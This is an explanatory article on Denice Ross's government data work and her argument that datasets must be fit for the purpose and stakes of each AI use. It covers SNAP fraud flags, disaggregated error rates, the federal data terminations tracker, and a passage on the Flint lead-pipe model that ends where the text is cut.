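# Denice Ross on data readiness and responsible AI in US federal agencies

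## Denice Ross's work and what she has said about AI

Denice Ross is an American specialist in government data. She served in the Biden White House as US Chief Data Scientist and then as Deputy US Chief Technology Officer, and now directs the Data Policy Institute at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonprofit science policy organization in Washington. Her main claim about AI is that data must be good enough for how a model will be used and what is at stake, and that the public should help judge whether the data meet that standard. Nearly all her public work concerns government data rather than AI, and she appears to have set out this claim at length only once, in a June 2026 podcast.

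### From New Orleans to the White House

Ross moved to New Orleans in 2001 to publish census data for a data intermediary, a nonprofit that sorts public datasets by neighborhood and makes them usable for residents and local groups. In 2005 Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80 percent of the city and scattered its residents, making the census figures "instantly historical", as she put it in Data-Smart City Solutions' June 2026 podcast *Federal Data, Local Impact*. She says this made her an advocate for the data the recovery needed, as well as an analyst of the data that existed. Figures can be accurate when an agency collects them and still be no use for the decision at hand, which is close to the lesson she now applies to AI.

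She then went to work in city hall, where she became Director of Enterprise Information. Mayor Mitch Landrieu took office in 2010 and promised to cut the number of blighted, storm-damaged properties by 10,000. The city's inspectors each recorded their findings in their own way on yellow pads and kept photographs in envelopes. On Microsoft's podcast *Future of Infrastructure* in September 2022, Ross said the city had to turn the pads into one electronic system and link it to data from demolition crews, the courts and state recovery offices. These were administrative data, records that an agency collects to run a program rather than to produce statistics. Her later warning about AI concerns the same kind of records.

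Under President Obama, Ross was a Presidential Innovation Fellow, one of the outside specialists the government brings in for short terms. In 2014 she co-founded the Police Data Initiative. Police had killed 18-year-old Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, that year, and police departments did not then release data on their use of force. Departments that joined the initiative committed to publishing at least three datasets, almost always including one on use of force. The initiative grew from 14 departments to 129 jurisdictions by the end of the Obama administration, according to FedScoop's September 2022 interview, *U.S. chief data scientist explains government’s push for greater use*.

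Those numbers count participants, not changes in policing, and Ross did not claim that policing had changed. She told FedScoop, "But we didn't create a mechanism for turning that data into action," and gave this as her reason for returning to government. She also recalled a police chief who kept one set of data to understand his community and another to report to Washington, so the federal reporting was just extra work for him.

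As Chief Data Scientist, Ross worked on disaggregated data, which is broken down by group or place to show differences. Her team kept a spreadsheet of the more than 375 programs in the 2021 infrastructure law and updated it every month so that towns without paid grant writers could find the money. The team also wanted the location of each funded project so that it could compare the spending with census data on need.

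### Which post she held, and when

MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported Ross's appointment as Chief Data Scientist on November 5, 2021. Cate Burgan reported for the same publication that Ross became Deputy US Chief Technology Officer for tech capacity in May 2023, and that Dominique Duval-Diop, then the deputy chief data scientist, succeeded her on May 16. Axios (2023) still listed Ross as a deputy that August. ITIF's *Denice Ross*, an undated profile on the site of a technology policy think tank, still gives her title as US Chief Data Scientist, above a biography from her earlier time at New America, another think tank.

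The date of her departure is less certain. In PolicyViz's *The Future of America's Data*, a podcast that seems to date from early 2026, the host said she had left at the end of 2024, and she murmured assent. But she also didn't correct him when he named the wrong post, one she had left in May 2023, so her assent is weak evidence. The date does fit with the end of the Biden administration in January 2025, and no source gives a different one.

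In October 2022, when Ross was Chief Data Scientist at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, that office's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) set out principles for automated systems. On March 28, 2024, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a binding memo usually known by its number, M-24-10. By then Ross was almost certainly a deputy chief technology officer, and she worked in a different office from the one that issued the memo.

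The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and technology and coordinates work across agencies, but agencies do not have to follow the frameworks it publishes. They must follow memos from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget and oversees how agencies run. In Ross's field, too, her team at OSTP pressed agencies to use more detailed data, while OMB was responsible for revising the federal standards for race and ethnicity data.

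Ross worked close to AI policy. According to a White House page, OSTP's technology team included both the Chief Data Scientist and the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office, which coordinated federal AI policy. Deirdre Mulligan, to whom Ross reported as a deputy, directed that office. Being on the same team doesn't show what Ross contributed to its AI work, however, and searches for her job title in this period can turn up Duval-Diop instead. Duval-Diop is the official in Nextgov's *White House efforts to get data equity-ready will also support AI* (2023). She is also the Chief Data Scientist who discussed data and machine learning with Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution in *A conversation with the U.S. chief data scientist* (2024), less than four weeks after M-24-10 came out.

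### Chief data officers and the Evidence Act

A chief data officer is responsible for what data an agency holds, how the agency documents and protects it, and who can use it. The US Chief Data Scientist holds a separate post, advising from the White House without running any agency's data. Most large agencies have a chief data officer because of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act (the Evidence Act), which President Trump signed in January 2019. The act requires agencies to plan what evidence they need for their decisions and to evaluate their programs. One part of it, the OPEN Government Data Act, requires each agency to appoint a chief data officer, keep an inventory of its data, and publish its public data in open, machine-readable form by default. It also set up a council of the chief data officers.

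Ross told PolicyViz that when she returned to government under Biden, she was struck that the major agencies now had chief data officers, data scientist positions and hiring pools. Federal policy documents often use the term "data readiness" for the condition of an agency's data, documentation and staff that lets it use AI reliably. Ross uses the word "capacity" instead, and she was not talking about AI.

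Ross praises the law most for its duty to consult. She told PolicyViz that federal data stewards must engage with the public about the value of their data and how to improve them. On the Data-Smart podcast, she said that chief data officers must engage with state and local data leaders, and she admitted that "those feedback loops are a little rusty right now". Either version of the duty gives some legal support to her view that the public should help judge data. But the duty as she describes it concerns datasets and their improvement, so it would not by itself give anyone a say in whether an agency should put a dataset into a particular model.

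Agencies are still carrying out the 2019 law. The official guidance in *Browse "open data" resources by category* includes a step-by-step guide to building a data inventory that meets the requirements of a later OMB memo, M-25-05. In FedScoop's *Meet the former U.S. data chief taking the 'Lorax' approach* (October 2026), Ross said she wants to have "civic infrastructure" ready for when chief data officers begin to engage with the public more.

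### The Data Policy Institute and the Federal Data Field Guide

A few weeks after the November 2024 election, Ross invited a group she calls federal data watchers to her dining room and covered the walls with Post-it notes about what might go wrong with federal data. Her current work grew out of that concern. She and her colleagues run dataindex.us, a site that monitors federal datasets and alerts users when an agency is accepting public comments on one of them. On June 30, 2026, the Federation of American Scientists launched the Data Policy Institute, with Ross as its head. The launch announcement (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) mentions AI once, as a force acting on the workforce that older federal data systems cannot easily track, but the remark is not Ross's.

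Ross also wrote the *Federal Data Field Guide* with Christopher Marcum, a former senior statistician at OMB, on a fellowship at the University of California, Berkeley. It came out in spring 2026, in April according to the Nebraska Library Commission's *Federal Data Field Guide* (2026) or in May according to FedScoop. The guide is a plain-language reference, laid out like a nature guide with animal mascots. It sorts federal data into eight categories: statistical, administrative, scientific, geospatial, reference, evaluation, accountability and navigation. Navigation data help people find their way around government services. In Federal News Network's *Federal data guide aims to demystify ‘patchwork’ of laws governing data sharing* (2026), Ross explained the guide's purpose by saying that a statistician, a geographer and a research scientist in the same room will talk past each other about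 what federal data are.

The sorting is useful because different laws and policies govern different data, and someone who wants to use or share a dataset has to know which ones apply. The same would be true of an agency that wants to build an AI system with the dataset, although Ross did not make that connection in the interview.

### Her remarks on AI

AI is a small part of what Ross has said in public. The six pieces below, five interviews and an essay, span her time in the White House and her work since. She discusses AI by name in two of them.

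| Date | Where | What she said that bears on AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | FedScoop interview | Nothing |
| September 2022 | Microsoft podcast | "Data science" can predict where lead pipes lie |
| Early 2026 | PolicyViz podcast | Self-driving cars need a shared federal source for location and elevation |
| May 2026 | Federal News Network interview | Nothing |
| June 2026 | Data-Smart City Solutions podcast | Data quality for AI models, public participation, and a model that predicted lead pipes in Flint, Michigan |
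| November 2026 | Essay with Melanie Klein | AI policy rests on data policy; AI safeguards are a "horizon" issue |

Ross's staff profile at the Federation of American Scientists, *Denice Ross*, lists seven pieces from June 2025 to November 2026, on subjects such as hurricanes, organ transplants and Alzheimer's disease. None has AI in its title or summary. She may have said more about AI in two recordings that seem to have no transcript, a guest lecture released as *Three Buckets of Concern* (2025) and the DailyScoop podcast on which FedScoop based its October 2026 article. The lecture was about risks to federal data, and the article is largely about vanishing datasets and the new institute.

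Even on the Data-Smart podcast, Ross discussed AI only near the end. The host, Stephen Goldsmith, had asked earlier about AI's access to data and when data quality is good enough, but she answered with crime statistics and didn't address AI. When he returned to the question, she argued that an agency should involve the public in any AI tool it builds on its data, and should check each dataset for "fitness for purpose", meaning whether it is accurate, complete and current enough for that specific use.

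The lead pipe example shows how her vocabulary has shifted. In 2022 she described a city that could find lead 15 percent of the time by digging equally in every council district, or closer to 70 percent of the time by using data science to predict where the pipes were. In 2026 she gave the same two figures for Flint and called the predictive tool an AI model. Her position on AI seems to be an older position on public data, applied to a new use.

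Her most general statement is the November 2026 essay *Why America Needs to Grow the Field of Data Policy*, which she wrote with Melanie Klein, a senior associate at the institute. They define data policy as the laws, executive actions, standards and practices that govern government data from collection onward. When they compare it with related fields, they call it "foundational" to AI policy, "because AI feeds on data", and add that particular uses of AI tend to get the attention instead.

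The bullet point contains no other argument, and this one is stronger for some systems than for others. If an agency builds a model on its own benefit records, the rules for those records affect what the model can do. But a commercial chatbot is trained mostly on text that no federal data policy governs, and Ross and Klein don't give enough support for the word "foundational" in that case.

Further down, they list "AI safeguards" and Tribal data sovereignty among the "horizon issues" that the *Field Guide* covers. The label is a little odd for late 2026, because OMB had been giving agencies binding instructions on AI risk since March 2024. Perhaps they meant that the subject is new to data policy.

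No public statement by Ross about the Blueprint or M-24-10 has come to light. Alondra Nelson, Sorelle Friedler and Ami Fields-Meyer announced the Blueprint for OSTP on October 4, 2022. About a month earlier, Ross had told FedScoop that her priorities for the rest of the year were a new subcommittee on equitable data and a working group on criminal justice statistics. AI was not among them. The lack of a statement does not show that she disagreed with either document or had no hand in it, since much of what White House staff do leaves no public record. But similarities between her argument and the text of the federal rules are not evidence that she shaped them.

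## Data quality, data supply and the stakes of an AI system's use

On the Data-Smart City Solutions podcast, Ross described a three-step check of whether data are fit for purpose. For each dataset it might put into a model, an agency first states what it will use the model for. It then works out the stakes, mainly what happens to people when the model is wrong. Finally, it decides whether the data are good enough for that use and those stakes. The result can differ from one use to another, so an agency can't certify a dataset once for all uses.

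Goldsmith, the host, summarized this as a rule that data quality must rise with the significance of the use, and Ross agreed. Her examples also show that two uses can need different things from the same data even when neither is especially serious, which his summary leaves out.

### Permits and Social Security numbers

After Katrina, Ross applied for a couple of building permits in New Orleans and made some false starts, which left three or four records attached to her address. The extra records did no harm at the permit office, where a clerk could look up the address and pick out the right permit. But an analyst counting permits to see where people were rebuilding would count her house several times. Ross says the data would be too poor to guide decisions about resources.

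How badly the duplicates would mislead the analyst depends on how they are spread across neighborhoods. If every neighborhood produced failed applications at the same rate, the totals would be too high but the ranking of neighborhoods would still be correct. If residents in one area filed far more failed applications than residents elsewhere, the analyst would see a building boom there that wasn't happening.

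Her other example is the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the federal food aid that states administer. Ross says states collect recipients' Social Security numbers "just as a rough sort of identification measure", and that the numbers are "never rigorously used". She argues that they aren't good enough for the federal government to use to detect fraud, because people might lose their benefits.

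Data collected for one purpose can be reliable for another. Ross also describes how New Orleans, Detroit and other cities with many vacant houses tracked their populations with data from a junk mail company, which had the best record of which addresses were receiving mail. The company had a business reason not to send mail to empty houses, so it kept that record accurate. A caseworker has much less reason to get the ninth digit of a Social Security number right. Ross doesn't make this comparison, but it suggests asking whether the people who collected a borrowed dataset had a reason to get the relevant field right.

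### How a small error rate produces mostly wrong flags

The SNAP example depends on arithmetic that Ross did not spell out. The figures here are invented and are not estimates for the real program.

Suppose a file holds 1,000,000 records, of which 2,000 are fraudulent, and a fraud detection tool catches 90 percent of those, or 1,800. The other 998,000 records belong to honest people. If 1 percent of these records contain a wrong Social Security number, and the tool flags every wrong number, it also flags 9,980 honest people. About 85 percent of its 11,780 flags are then wrong. Even a small error rate among honest records can produce more false flags than correct ones, because honest records outnumber fraudulent ones by 499 to 1.

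| Honest records with a wrong number (invented) | Honest people flagged | Fraudulent records flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,980 | 1,800 | 85% |
| 0.18% | 1,796 | 1,800 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 998 | 1,800 | 36% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1,800 | 5% |

The result also depends on how common fraud is. With 20,000 fraudulent records instead of 2,000, and the same 1 percent error rate, about 35 percent of the flags would be wrong.

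The same 1 percent error hardly affects an estimate of the caseload. To find out how many people receive SNAP, an official counts the records, and a wrong digit in a record doesn't change the count. Even if every bad number led the official to miss a person or count someone twice, the total would be off by only about 1 percent, which is close enough for most budgeting.

The calculation's weakest assumption is that every wrong number produces a flag. A tool that compares each number with the name and birth date held by the Social Security Administration would catch nearly all of them, but a tool that only looks for dead people's numbers would miss most typing errors. The harm also depends on what the agency does after a flag. If a caseworker contacts the household first, the 9,980 mistakes take up staff time and cause some worry, but if the agency cuts off benefits automatically, people lose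 money for food. So an agency can sometimes meet Ross's standard by changing what happens after a flag, without cleaning the data.

### What is known about the numbers in SNAP files

"Never rigorously used" is too strong a description of the rules. Federal SNAP regulations require states to verify households' Social Security numbers with the Social Security Administration and to record in the file when a number has been verified. But a state may not delay benefits for an otherwise eligible household just to wait for that check, so its files can lawfully contain unverified numbers. A newborn can also join a household's case before receiving a number.

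States also seem to fall short of the rules. California Insider's *SNAP Benefits Go to 186,000 Dead People* reported that states did not always match recipients against Social Security's death records, and that dead members of a household sometimes stayed on the rolls. Ross could more safely say that states must verify the numbers but that some are unverified or out of date.

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which runs SNAP at the federal level, has already analyzed files from the states that supplied them. USDA (2026) describes flagging Social Security numbers that appeared more than once, within a state or across states, and using Social Security data to identify recipients who had died. It also looked for "synthetic identity patterns", such as one name and birth date under different numbers, or a number like 123-45-6789. Someone inventing an identity might enter that number, but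 a clerk might also enter it because the software won't save a record without one, and no one can tell from the file alone which happened. USDA returned its flags to the states.

These checks are matching rules that need no AI. Ross's example is about fraud detection in general, and she extends the lesson to AI models.

States have disputed some of the federal findings. According to Global Food Institute's *Stacy Dean Weighs In on Public Trust Amid SNAP Scrutiny*, which draws on reporting by POLITICO, USDA flagged an Ohio recipient over 110 years old as potentially fraudulent, and Ohio replied with a Social Security document showing that the person was alive. Ohio also contested $59.7 million in costs that USDA's inspector general had questioned, arguing in part that the data the inspector general requested were "insufficient". This objection is close to Ross's own argument, but Ohio had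 money at stake, and one mistaken flag is little evidence of how often the flags are wrong.

No measured rate of wrong Social Security numbers in SNAP files has been found. The error rates that people usually quote cover payments of the wrong amount, both too high and too low. Agri-Pulse's *States respond to claims of fraud in SNAP*, citing the Congressional Research Service, gives a national payment error rate of 11.68 percent for fiscal 2023, up from 6.8 percent in fiscal 2018. CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* (2026) puts it at almost 11 percent. The Congressional Research Service stresses that errors are not the same as fraud. A household with a correct Social Security number can still get the wrong amount because the state miscalculated its income, so it would be a mistake to use 11 percent in the calculation above.

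### The federal demand for state records

In 2025 USDA demanded five years of SNAP records from the states, including names, Social Security numbers, birth dates and addresses. A group of states and the District of Columbia sued in July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. United States Department of Agriculture*. On October 15 Judge Maxine Chesney issued an injunction barring USDA from withholding SNAP funding from the states that had refused to provide the records. USDA renewed its demand in November, and Chesney extended the injunction to cover it in February 2026.

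USDA asked for the records again in May 2026, and in June the Justice Department sued Kentucky, Pennsylvania, Michigan and Minnesota for them. Chesney declined to block those four suits because the law requires such cases to go ahead where each state agency is located, according to *States, D.C. Can’t Enjoin 4 USDA SNAP Data Suits Despite Issue Overlap* (Mealey's, 2026). A federal judge in Michigan paused that state's case until the California court rules on the issue the two cases share, according to *Feds' Mich. SNAP Records Fight Paused Pending Calif. Ruling* (Law360).

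The accuracy of the numbers has played little part in the rulings. Chesney relied mainly on the SNAP law's limits on who may see recipients' data, and on USDA's failure to agree on security arrangements with the states. She came closest to Ross's concern in October 2025, when she found that USDA had not adequately shown that the data would help eliminate fraud and waste, but she did not base that finding on how much of the data was wrong.

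Most states had complied by then or have since. The Justice Department puts the number at 28 jurisdictions in one sentence and 29 states in the next. It says the states' data indicate billions of dollars a year in overpayments and fraud, but it gives no error rate for the matching. So the reuse that Ross warned about in June 2026 was already happening. It is unknown how many people have lost benefits because of a wrong number.

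### Why Ross thinks quality cannot be assumed

Ross's test is whether the data are good enough, and much of her current work is about whether they will stay that way. Part of her concern is that federal data are fragmented. She told PolicyViz she had heard that the federal government collects rainfall data in dozens of ways. She also said that when she worked in New Orleans city hall, she had trouble finding out which federal dataset was best for planning for future storms. Anyone building a flood model would face the same choice.

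She also describes a tension between stable standards and quick answers. Shared federal standards let a city compare itself with other cities and with its own past, but they are slow to change. For example, the FBI's crime data standard did not require police to report non-fatal shootings, so some local departments added the question. By Ross's account, the FBI then added the question to its standard in the six months before the June 2026 podcast, and the change now has to spread to 18,000 law enforcement agencies.

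The FBI also takes nine months after the end of each year to process its annual crime figures. The Real-Time Crime Index, which Jeff Asher launched in September 2024, collects data directly from local jurisdictions and publishes a national estimate every month. By Ross's test, the better source depends on the use. A researcher evaluating a policy over ten years would want the FBI's figures, while a mayor deciding what to do next month would want the index. A model trained on records from before and after the new shootings question was added could also register the change in the form as a rise in violence.

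Sometimes a private company has the best data. After Superstorm Sandy in 2012, federal staff called gas stations to ask whether they were open. Ross thinks the app GasBuddy, whose users report prices as they fill up, would have been a better source. But the public would then depend on the company's willingness to share its data.

Staff losses are a newer problem. On the Data-Smart City Solutions podcast, Ross said she expected more federal datasets to arrive late or with less detail, and that agencies had stopped supporting many of the tools that made data easy to get. She told FedScoop that the loss of federal capacity might be the hardest damage to recover from. Data Rescue Project's *Understanding Federal Data Loss and Future Directions*, which summarizes a report by her co-author Christopher Marcum, explains that agencies with fewer staff have less time for metadata, the documentation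 that describes what a dataset contains. It adds that most of the cuts were probably legal under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the law on federal forms and surveys.

Poor documentation may do more damage to AI projects than missing data. A team notices when a dataset disappears, but a dataset with no record of how the agency collected it will load into a model without any warning.

### Counting the datasets that have ended

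Ross's team at dataindex.us keeps a public list of federal data lost since January 2025, the *Federal Data Terminations Tracker*. As of October 5, 2026, it had 375 entries. Of these, 38 were datasets that agencies had ended, and 337 were removals, where a dataset continues without some of its variables. The removed variables are most often gender identity, sexual orientation, race or ethnicity. The tracker doesn't count deleted web pages, which Ross told PolicyViz numbered in the thousands, compared with dozens of ended data collections.

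The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do We Track Terminations of Federal Data?* (2026) explains what its team counts as a termination. The team counts surveys that no longer go out. It also counts discontinued products built from other data, if outsiders could not easily reproduce them or if they would lose their purpose outside government. The team requires primary evidence for each entry, such as an agency notice or a regulatory filing, and excludes data that agencies have since restored. It counts whole products instead of files, so 350 discontinued series in the Producer Price Index make one entry.

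This is why the tracker's total is so much lower than the "3,000 datasets" that news reports often cite. That number comes from an early 2025 drop in the catalog on data.gov, the government's data portal. Harvard's Library Innovation Lab later saw the catalog grow by 6,000 entries in one month and shrink by 2,000 the next, and noted that such swings happen naturally when agencies reorganize their websites.

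The team had counted 28 ended products in July 2026. The rise to 38 by October does not necessarily mean that ten more ended in those months, because some agencies never announce a termination and the team may find it much later. Agencies retire data under every administration, so the team has to judge which losses go beyond the usual turnover. It lists USDA's Mink Survey, even though the mink industry had been shrinking for years, because mink farms were a known site of COVID transmission. The team's explanation is inconsistent in at least one case. One passage describes the Bureau of Economic Analysis's discontinued tables as a single entry and gives metropolitan GDP as the example, but a later one says the end of the metropolitan statistics was ordinary and does not count.

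Some of the information listed in the tracker is still available elsewhere. For example, the tracker includes the national tally of billion-dollar weather disasters, which the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration stopped updating in 2025. The nonprofit Climate Central hired the scientist who led the tally and continues it with the same method. A model that used those figures could probably switch to the new source.

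### Which AI systems the losses could harm

The AI systems most at risk are those that need current data on something only the government measures. USDA ended the Food Security Supplement, calling it "redundant", though Ross considers the survey the best measure of childhood hunger and of state-level food insecurity. A tool that used the survey to predict demand at food banks could keep running on old results, but its predictions would probably get worse as conditions changed. This problem may be common, since *True impact of data removals by policy domain* finds that more than half of the terminations ended collections that tracked something over time.

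When a variable is removed from a dataset, the model may work as well as before, but nobody can use that dataset to check how it performs for the people the variable identified. Deleting web pages most affects chatbots and search tools that draw their answers from public sites.

Operators may also get little warning. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency must invite public comment before it makes a substantive change to a survey, but usually not before it ends one. Data from satellites and sensors typically have no legal notice requirement.

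These harms are plausible, but nobody appears to have demonstrated one. Ross has not named an AI system that became less accurate because a federal dataset ended, and the Federation of American Scientists does not mention AI in its explanation of the tracker. Demonstrating such harm would require comparing a system's accuracy before and after it lost a data source.

### AI-ready data and the argument against waiting

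Others in federal data policy start with the format of the data. The Commerce Department, for example, has promoted "AI-ready" data, meaning data that software can find, read and interpret without a person to explain them. Such data require consistent machine-readable files and metadata that define each field. A SNAP file could meet these requirements and still contain many wrong Social Security numbers.

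Someone applying Ross's test would need good metadata. States are supposed to record which Social Security numbers they have verified. If the data included this record for each number, a federal analyst could set the unverified ones aside before flagging anyone. An agency can also do the work on formats and documentation once for every later user, while Ross's test has to be repeated for each new use. That takes staff time, which she says agencies are losing.

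Oliver Wise, a former chief data officer at the Commerce Department, warns that waiting for a complete data inventory paralyzes agencies. Ross's test is compatible with this warning, because an agency only has to check the datasets that a particular use requires. An agency could give clerks an AI tool for searching building permits right away, even with duplicates in the records, and take much longer over a tool that affects benefits.

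Using imperfect data may also improve them. Goldsmith recalled a meeting about 30 years ago where an FBI official refused to let local governments use the bureau's crime data because they contained too many errors. Goldsmith suspected that the errors existed because nobody was using the data. The SNAP files offer some support for this, since matching them against death records can reveal people who should have been taken off the rolls. But when benefits are at stake, people may discover the errors by losing their food aid. A trial in which caseworkers check the flags and nobody's benefits change would find many of the same errors with much less risk.

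A team that starts with one use in mind and no inventory may settle for the first suitable dataset it finds. Ross's trouble with rainfall data suggests that the team may never learn that another agency has a better one.

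## Bias, disaggregated data and public participation

Data that is good enough on average can still be much worse for some people than for others. Ross told PolicyViz that her job as Chief Data Scientist was to build "the data backbone" that would let the government disaggregate data, identify disparities and fix them. The right breakdown depends on the question. Someone planning an evacuation, for example, needs to know which neighborhoods have many households without a car.

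Ross gave Microsoft an example from her work on the infrastructure law. If few people from persistently poor counties in the South attended a series of webinars, her team would work harder to reach those counties, even though total attendance might have looked fine.

### How an average hides a gap

The same thing can happen with an AI model. Suppose a state uses a model to decide 10,000 benefit applications, and 1,000 of the applicants belong to a minority group.

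| Group | Applicants | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 9,000 | 360 | 4% |
| Minority | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 560 | 5.6% |

An agency might accept an overall error rate of 5.6 percent, but the model is wrong about one in five minority applicants. Once the agency knows this, it can look for the cause, have caseworkers decide those applications, or drop the model.

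If the application form never asked about group membership, the agency can't divide its 560 errors by group. Even if it knows from other sources that 1,000 applicants belong to the minority, their error rate could be anywhere from 0 to 56 percent. Testing the model on more applications wouldn't help, because those records would lack the same field. The agency should also separate wrongful denials from wrongful approvals, since two groups can have the same error rate while one is wrongly denied benefits far more often.

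Ross does not appear to have made this argument about AI in public. She came closest in the Microsoft podcast, where she said that a model for finding lead pipes would include disaggregated data on housing age and income. In that example, the data help the model make predictions, and she did not discuss checking its errors by group. It is reasonable to infer that her equity work supports such checks, but she did not draw that inference herself.

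Ross's successor, Duval-Diop, did connect the two subjects, saying that preparing data for AI "poses some of the same challenges" as preparing them for equity assessments, Nextgov reported in June 2023. She also said agencies should examine the inequities in the systems that produce the data. During the Biden administration, the Federation of American Scientists, where Ross later worked, published a memo urging a White House subcommittee she co-chaired to write guidelines on race data for the government's purchases of AI.

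### What the White House did, and what is left

The subcommittee grew out of the Equitable Data Working Group, which President Biden created in January 2021 through an executive order on racial equity. Alondra Nelson of OSTP and Margo Schwab of OMB chaired the group. The Equitable Data Working Group's *A Vision for Equitable Data* (2022) made five recommendations:

- make disaggregated data the norm while protecting privacy
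- make more use of data the government already holds
- build agencies' capacity to assess whether programs are fair
- work with other levels of government and with a wider range of researchers
- give the public the means to hold the government to account

According to the report, agencies often asked the group how to break down their lists of program participants by demographics, because they had generally collected only the demographic data they needed to decide eligibility. The group suggested matching program records with data held elsewhere in government. In one trial, it arranged for the Treasury to share records of pandemic relief payments with the Census Bureau so that the bureau could analyze who had received the payments. The report does not mention AI, but an agency could use the same method to check an AI model without adding a question to its forms. The matching would work least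 well for people who are missing from the other data.

Ross's team was responsible for carrying out some of the recommendations. In September 2022 she told FedScoop that agencies were a "mixed bag" at collecting disaggregated data and using them properly. She praised a new catalog of data on Asian, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander populations. She also advised agencies not to add a "some other race" category to their forms, because it makes the data hard to use.

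By then the working group was becoming the Subcommittee on Equitable Data, part of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the government. The council's *Progress on Implementation of the Recommendations of the Equitable Data Working Group* (2023) lists Ross as one of several co-chairs, alongside officials from OMB and the Departments of Education and Labor, so the group's work can't be credited to her alone.

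President Trump revoked the 2021 order on January 20, 2025. No later work by the subcommittee has been found. Agencies have since removed demographic variables from many datasets. Ross told Data-Smart City Solutions that these included fields in the 988 crisis hotline data and the National Crime Victimization Survey.

Much of what remains predates the order. The American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large ongoing household survey, still provides neighborhood figures on race, income and car ownership. Congress requires the national assessment of student achievement and specifies in law which demographic attributes it must cover. Ross says the federal data collection on police use of force has no such legal protection. OMB revised the federal race and ethnicity categories in March 2024, which Ross considers good progress, but it gave agencies until 2029 to adopt them.

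### Objections to collecting more detail

People in small groups are easier to re-identify. If a county publishes benefit figures by race, age and disability, one cell of the table may represent a single person, whose identity neighbors can guess. The working group accepted this risk and recommended that agencies produce their breakdowns with the help of the federal statistical agencies, which have experience in preventing such disclosures. For an AI test, an agency could let a few analysts see the individual records and publish error rates only for groups above a certain size, though the records could still leak.

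Privacy rules can also stop an agency from running the test. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Data Challenges and Privacy Protections for Safeguarding Civil Rights in Government* (2024) describes a conflict between this testing and data minimization, the principle that an organization should collect only the data it needs. Some agencies don't need racial data to run a program but do need it to check whether an AI tool treats applicants equally. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Advisers Urge US Agencies to Fight Bias by Collecting Data* (2024), the committee advised agencies to collect enough information to reduce bias while guarding against privacy risks.

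Small samples are also noisy. Suppose the state in the example above tests its model on only 20 minority applicants. It should expect four errors, but about one time in five it would find two or fewer, and might conclude that the error rate was no more than half its true level. With 200 applicants, the measured rate would usually fall between 14 and 26 percent. Larger samples cost money, so the working group also suggested combining several years of survey data. The American Community Survey already does this for neighborhoods, so its neighborhood figures are five-year averages and can miss recent changes.

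The risk of misuse is harder to deal with, because later officials may not keep the promises made when an agency collected the data. USDA's demand for states' SNAP records shows how data people gave to get food aid can be reused to detect fraud. People who expect this may give false answers or stop applying. An agency has a good case for recording a sensitive field when the group it identifies is likely to be harmed by the model's errors and the law limits how officials can use the answers. Without those limits, a one-time study of volunteers may be better than a permanent field in everyone's file.

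### Data that some neighborhoods never produce

Disaggregated data can only show differences in what someone has recorded. In Route Fifty's *Lack of Equitable Data Is Harming Underserved Communities* (2022), Ross warned against relying only on the data already available. Several of her examples concern places with less data, or older data, than others.

The most recent example is from Fairfax County, Virginia. A county representative told Ross that calls to 311, the number for non-emergency requests, had fallen in Hispanic neighborhoods. Ross says residents still had problems but didn't feel comfortable calling the government. If the county trained a model on those calls to decide where to send repair crews, the model would wrongly predict that these neighborhoods needed fewer repairs. Breaking the calls down by ethnicity would show the decline but not the reason for it. The account is secondhand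 and includes no figures, but the mechanism is plausible.

After Hurricane Katrina, some New Orleans neighborhoods surveyed their own damaged houses. Residents of well-off neighborhoods could buy database software, walk the streets and use their findings to press city hall. Poorer neighborhoods lacked the money for software and the time to do surveys, so they also ended up with less data about their damage.

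Money can also change what governments count. Ross told Microsoft about reporting that Oklahoma's count of abandoned oil and gas wells rose from about 2,800 to nearly 18,000 once federal funds were available to plug them, even though the wells already existed.

Her Street View example is less well supported. When she and her colleagues tried to use Google's street-level photographs to track the condition of houses after Katrina, they found newer images of the Garden District and the French Quarter than of Village de l'Est, a New Orleans East neighborhood with a large Vietnamese community. But Wang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Street View for Whom?*, found nearly the opposite pattern in Atlanta, Chicago and Seattle, where suburban or richer areas tended to have older images. The relationships were modest, and in Detroit they were mostly weak or absent.

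Both findings may reflect density more than wealth. The best predictor of newer images in the 2025 study was the share of residents who walk to work, and the French Quarter is far more walkable than Village de l'Est. Image dates can also vary within a neighborhood. In *Using google street view for systematic observation of the built environment*, Curtis, Curtis and colleagues (2013) counted 135 date changes in less than three square kilometers of the city's Lower Ninth Ward.

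This matters more now that researchers use AI to analyze the images. Stanford HAI's *How Natural Disasters Exacerbate Inequity* (2025) describes a study of damaged buildings in 16 states, which found that lots in poor areas often stayed empty for years after the buildings on them were destroyed. Anyone comparing images this way has to check when they were taken, because an old photograph will still show an empty lot after someone has rebuilt the house.

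### Predicting lead pipes in Flint

Ross's main example of public participation in AI comes from Flint, Michigan. In April 2014 a state-appointed emergency manager switched the city's water supply to the Flint River without proper corrosion control. Lead leached from the service lines, the pipes that connect each home to the water main. The city wanted to replace the dangerous lines but didn't know which homes had them.

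Ross credits "technologists from Georgia" with the model that helped. One of the team's leaders had moved to Georgia Tech, but most of the team was at the University of Michigan. The model estimated the probability that a home's line contained lead or galvanized steel (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, *ActiveRemediation*, 2018). The team had data on the age, value and location of 55,893 properties, along with water tests and state inspections of the pipes inside more than 3,000 homes. It also had old city maps and over 100,000 handwritten index cards from the water department's basement. These records were unreliable. When crews checked homes listed as having copper pipes, they found a hazardous section in about a quarter of them.

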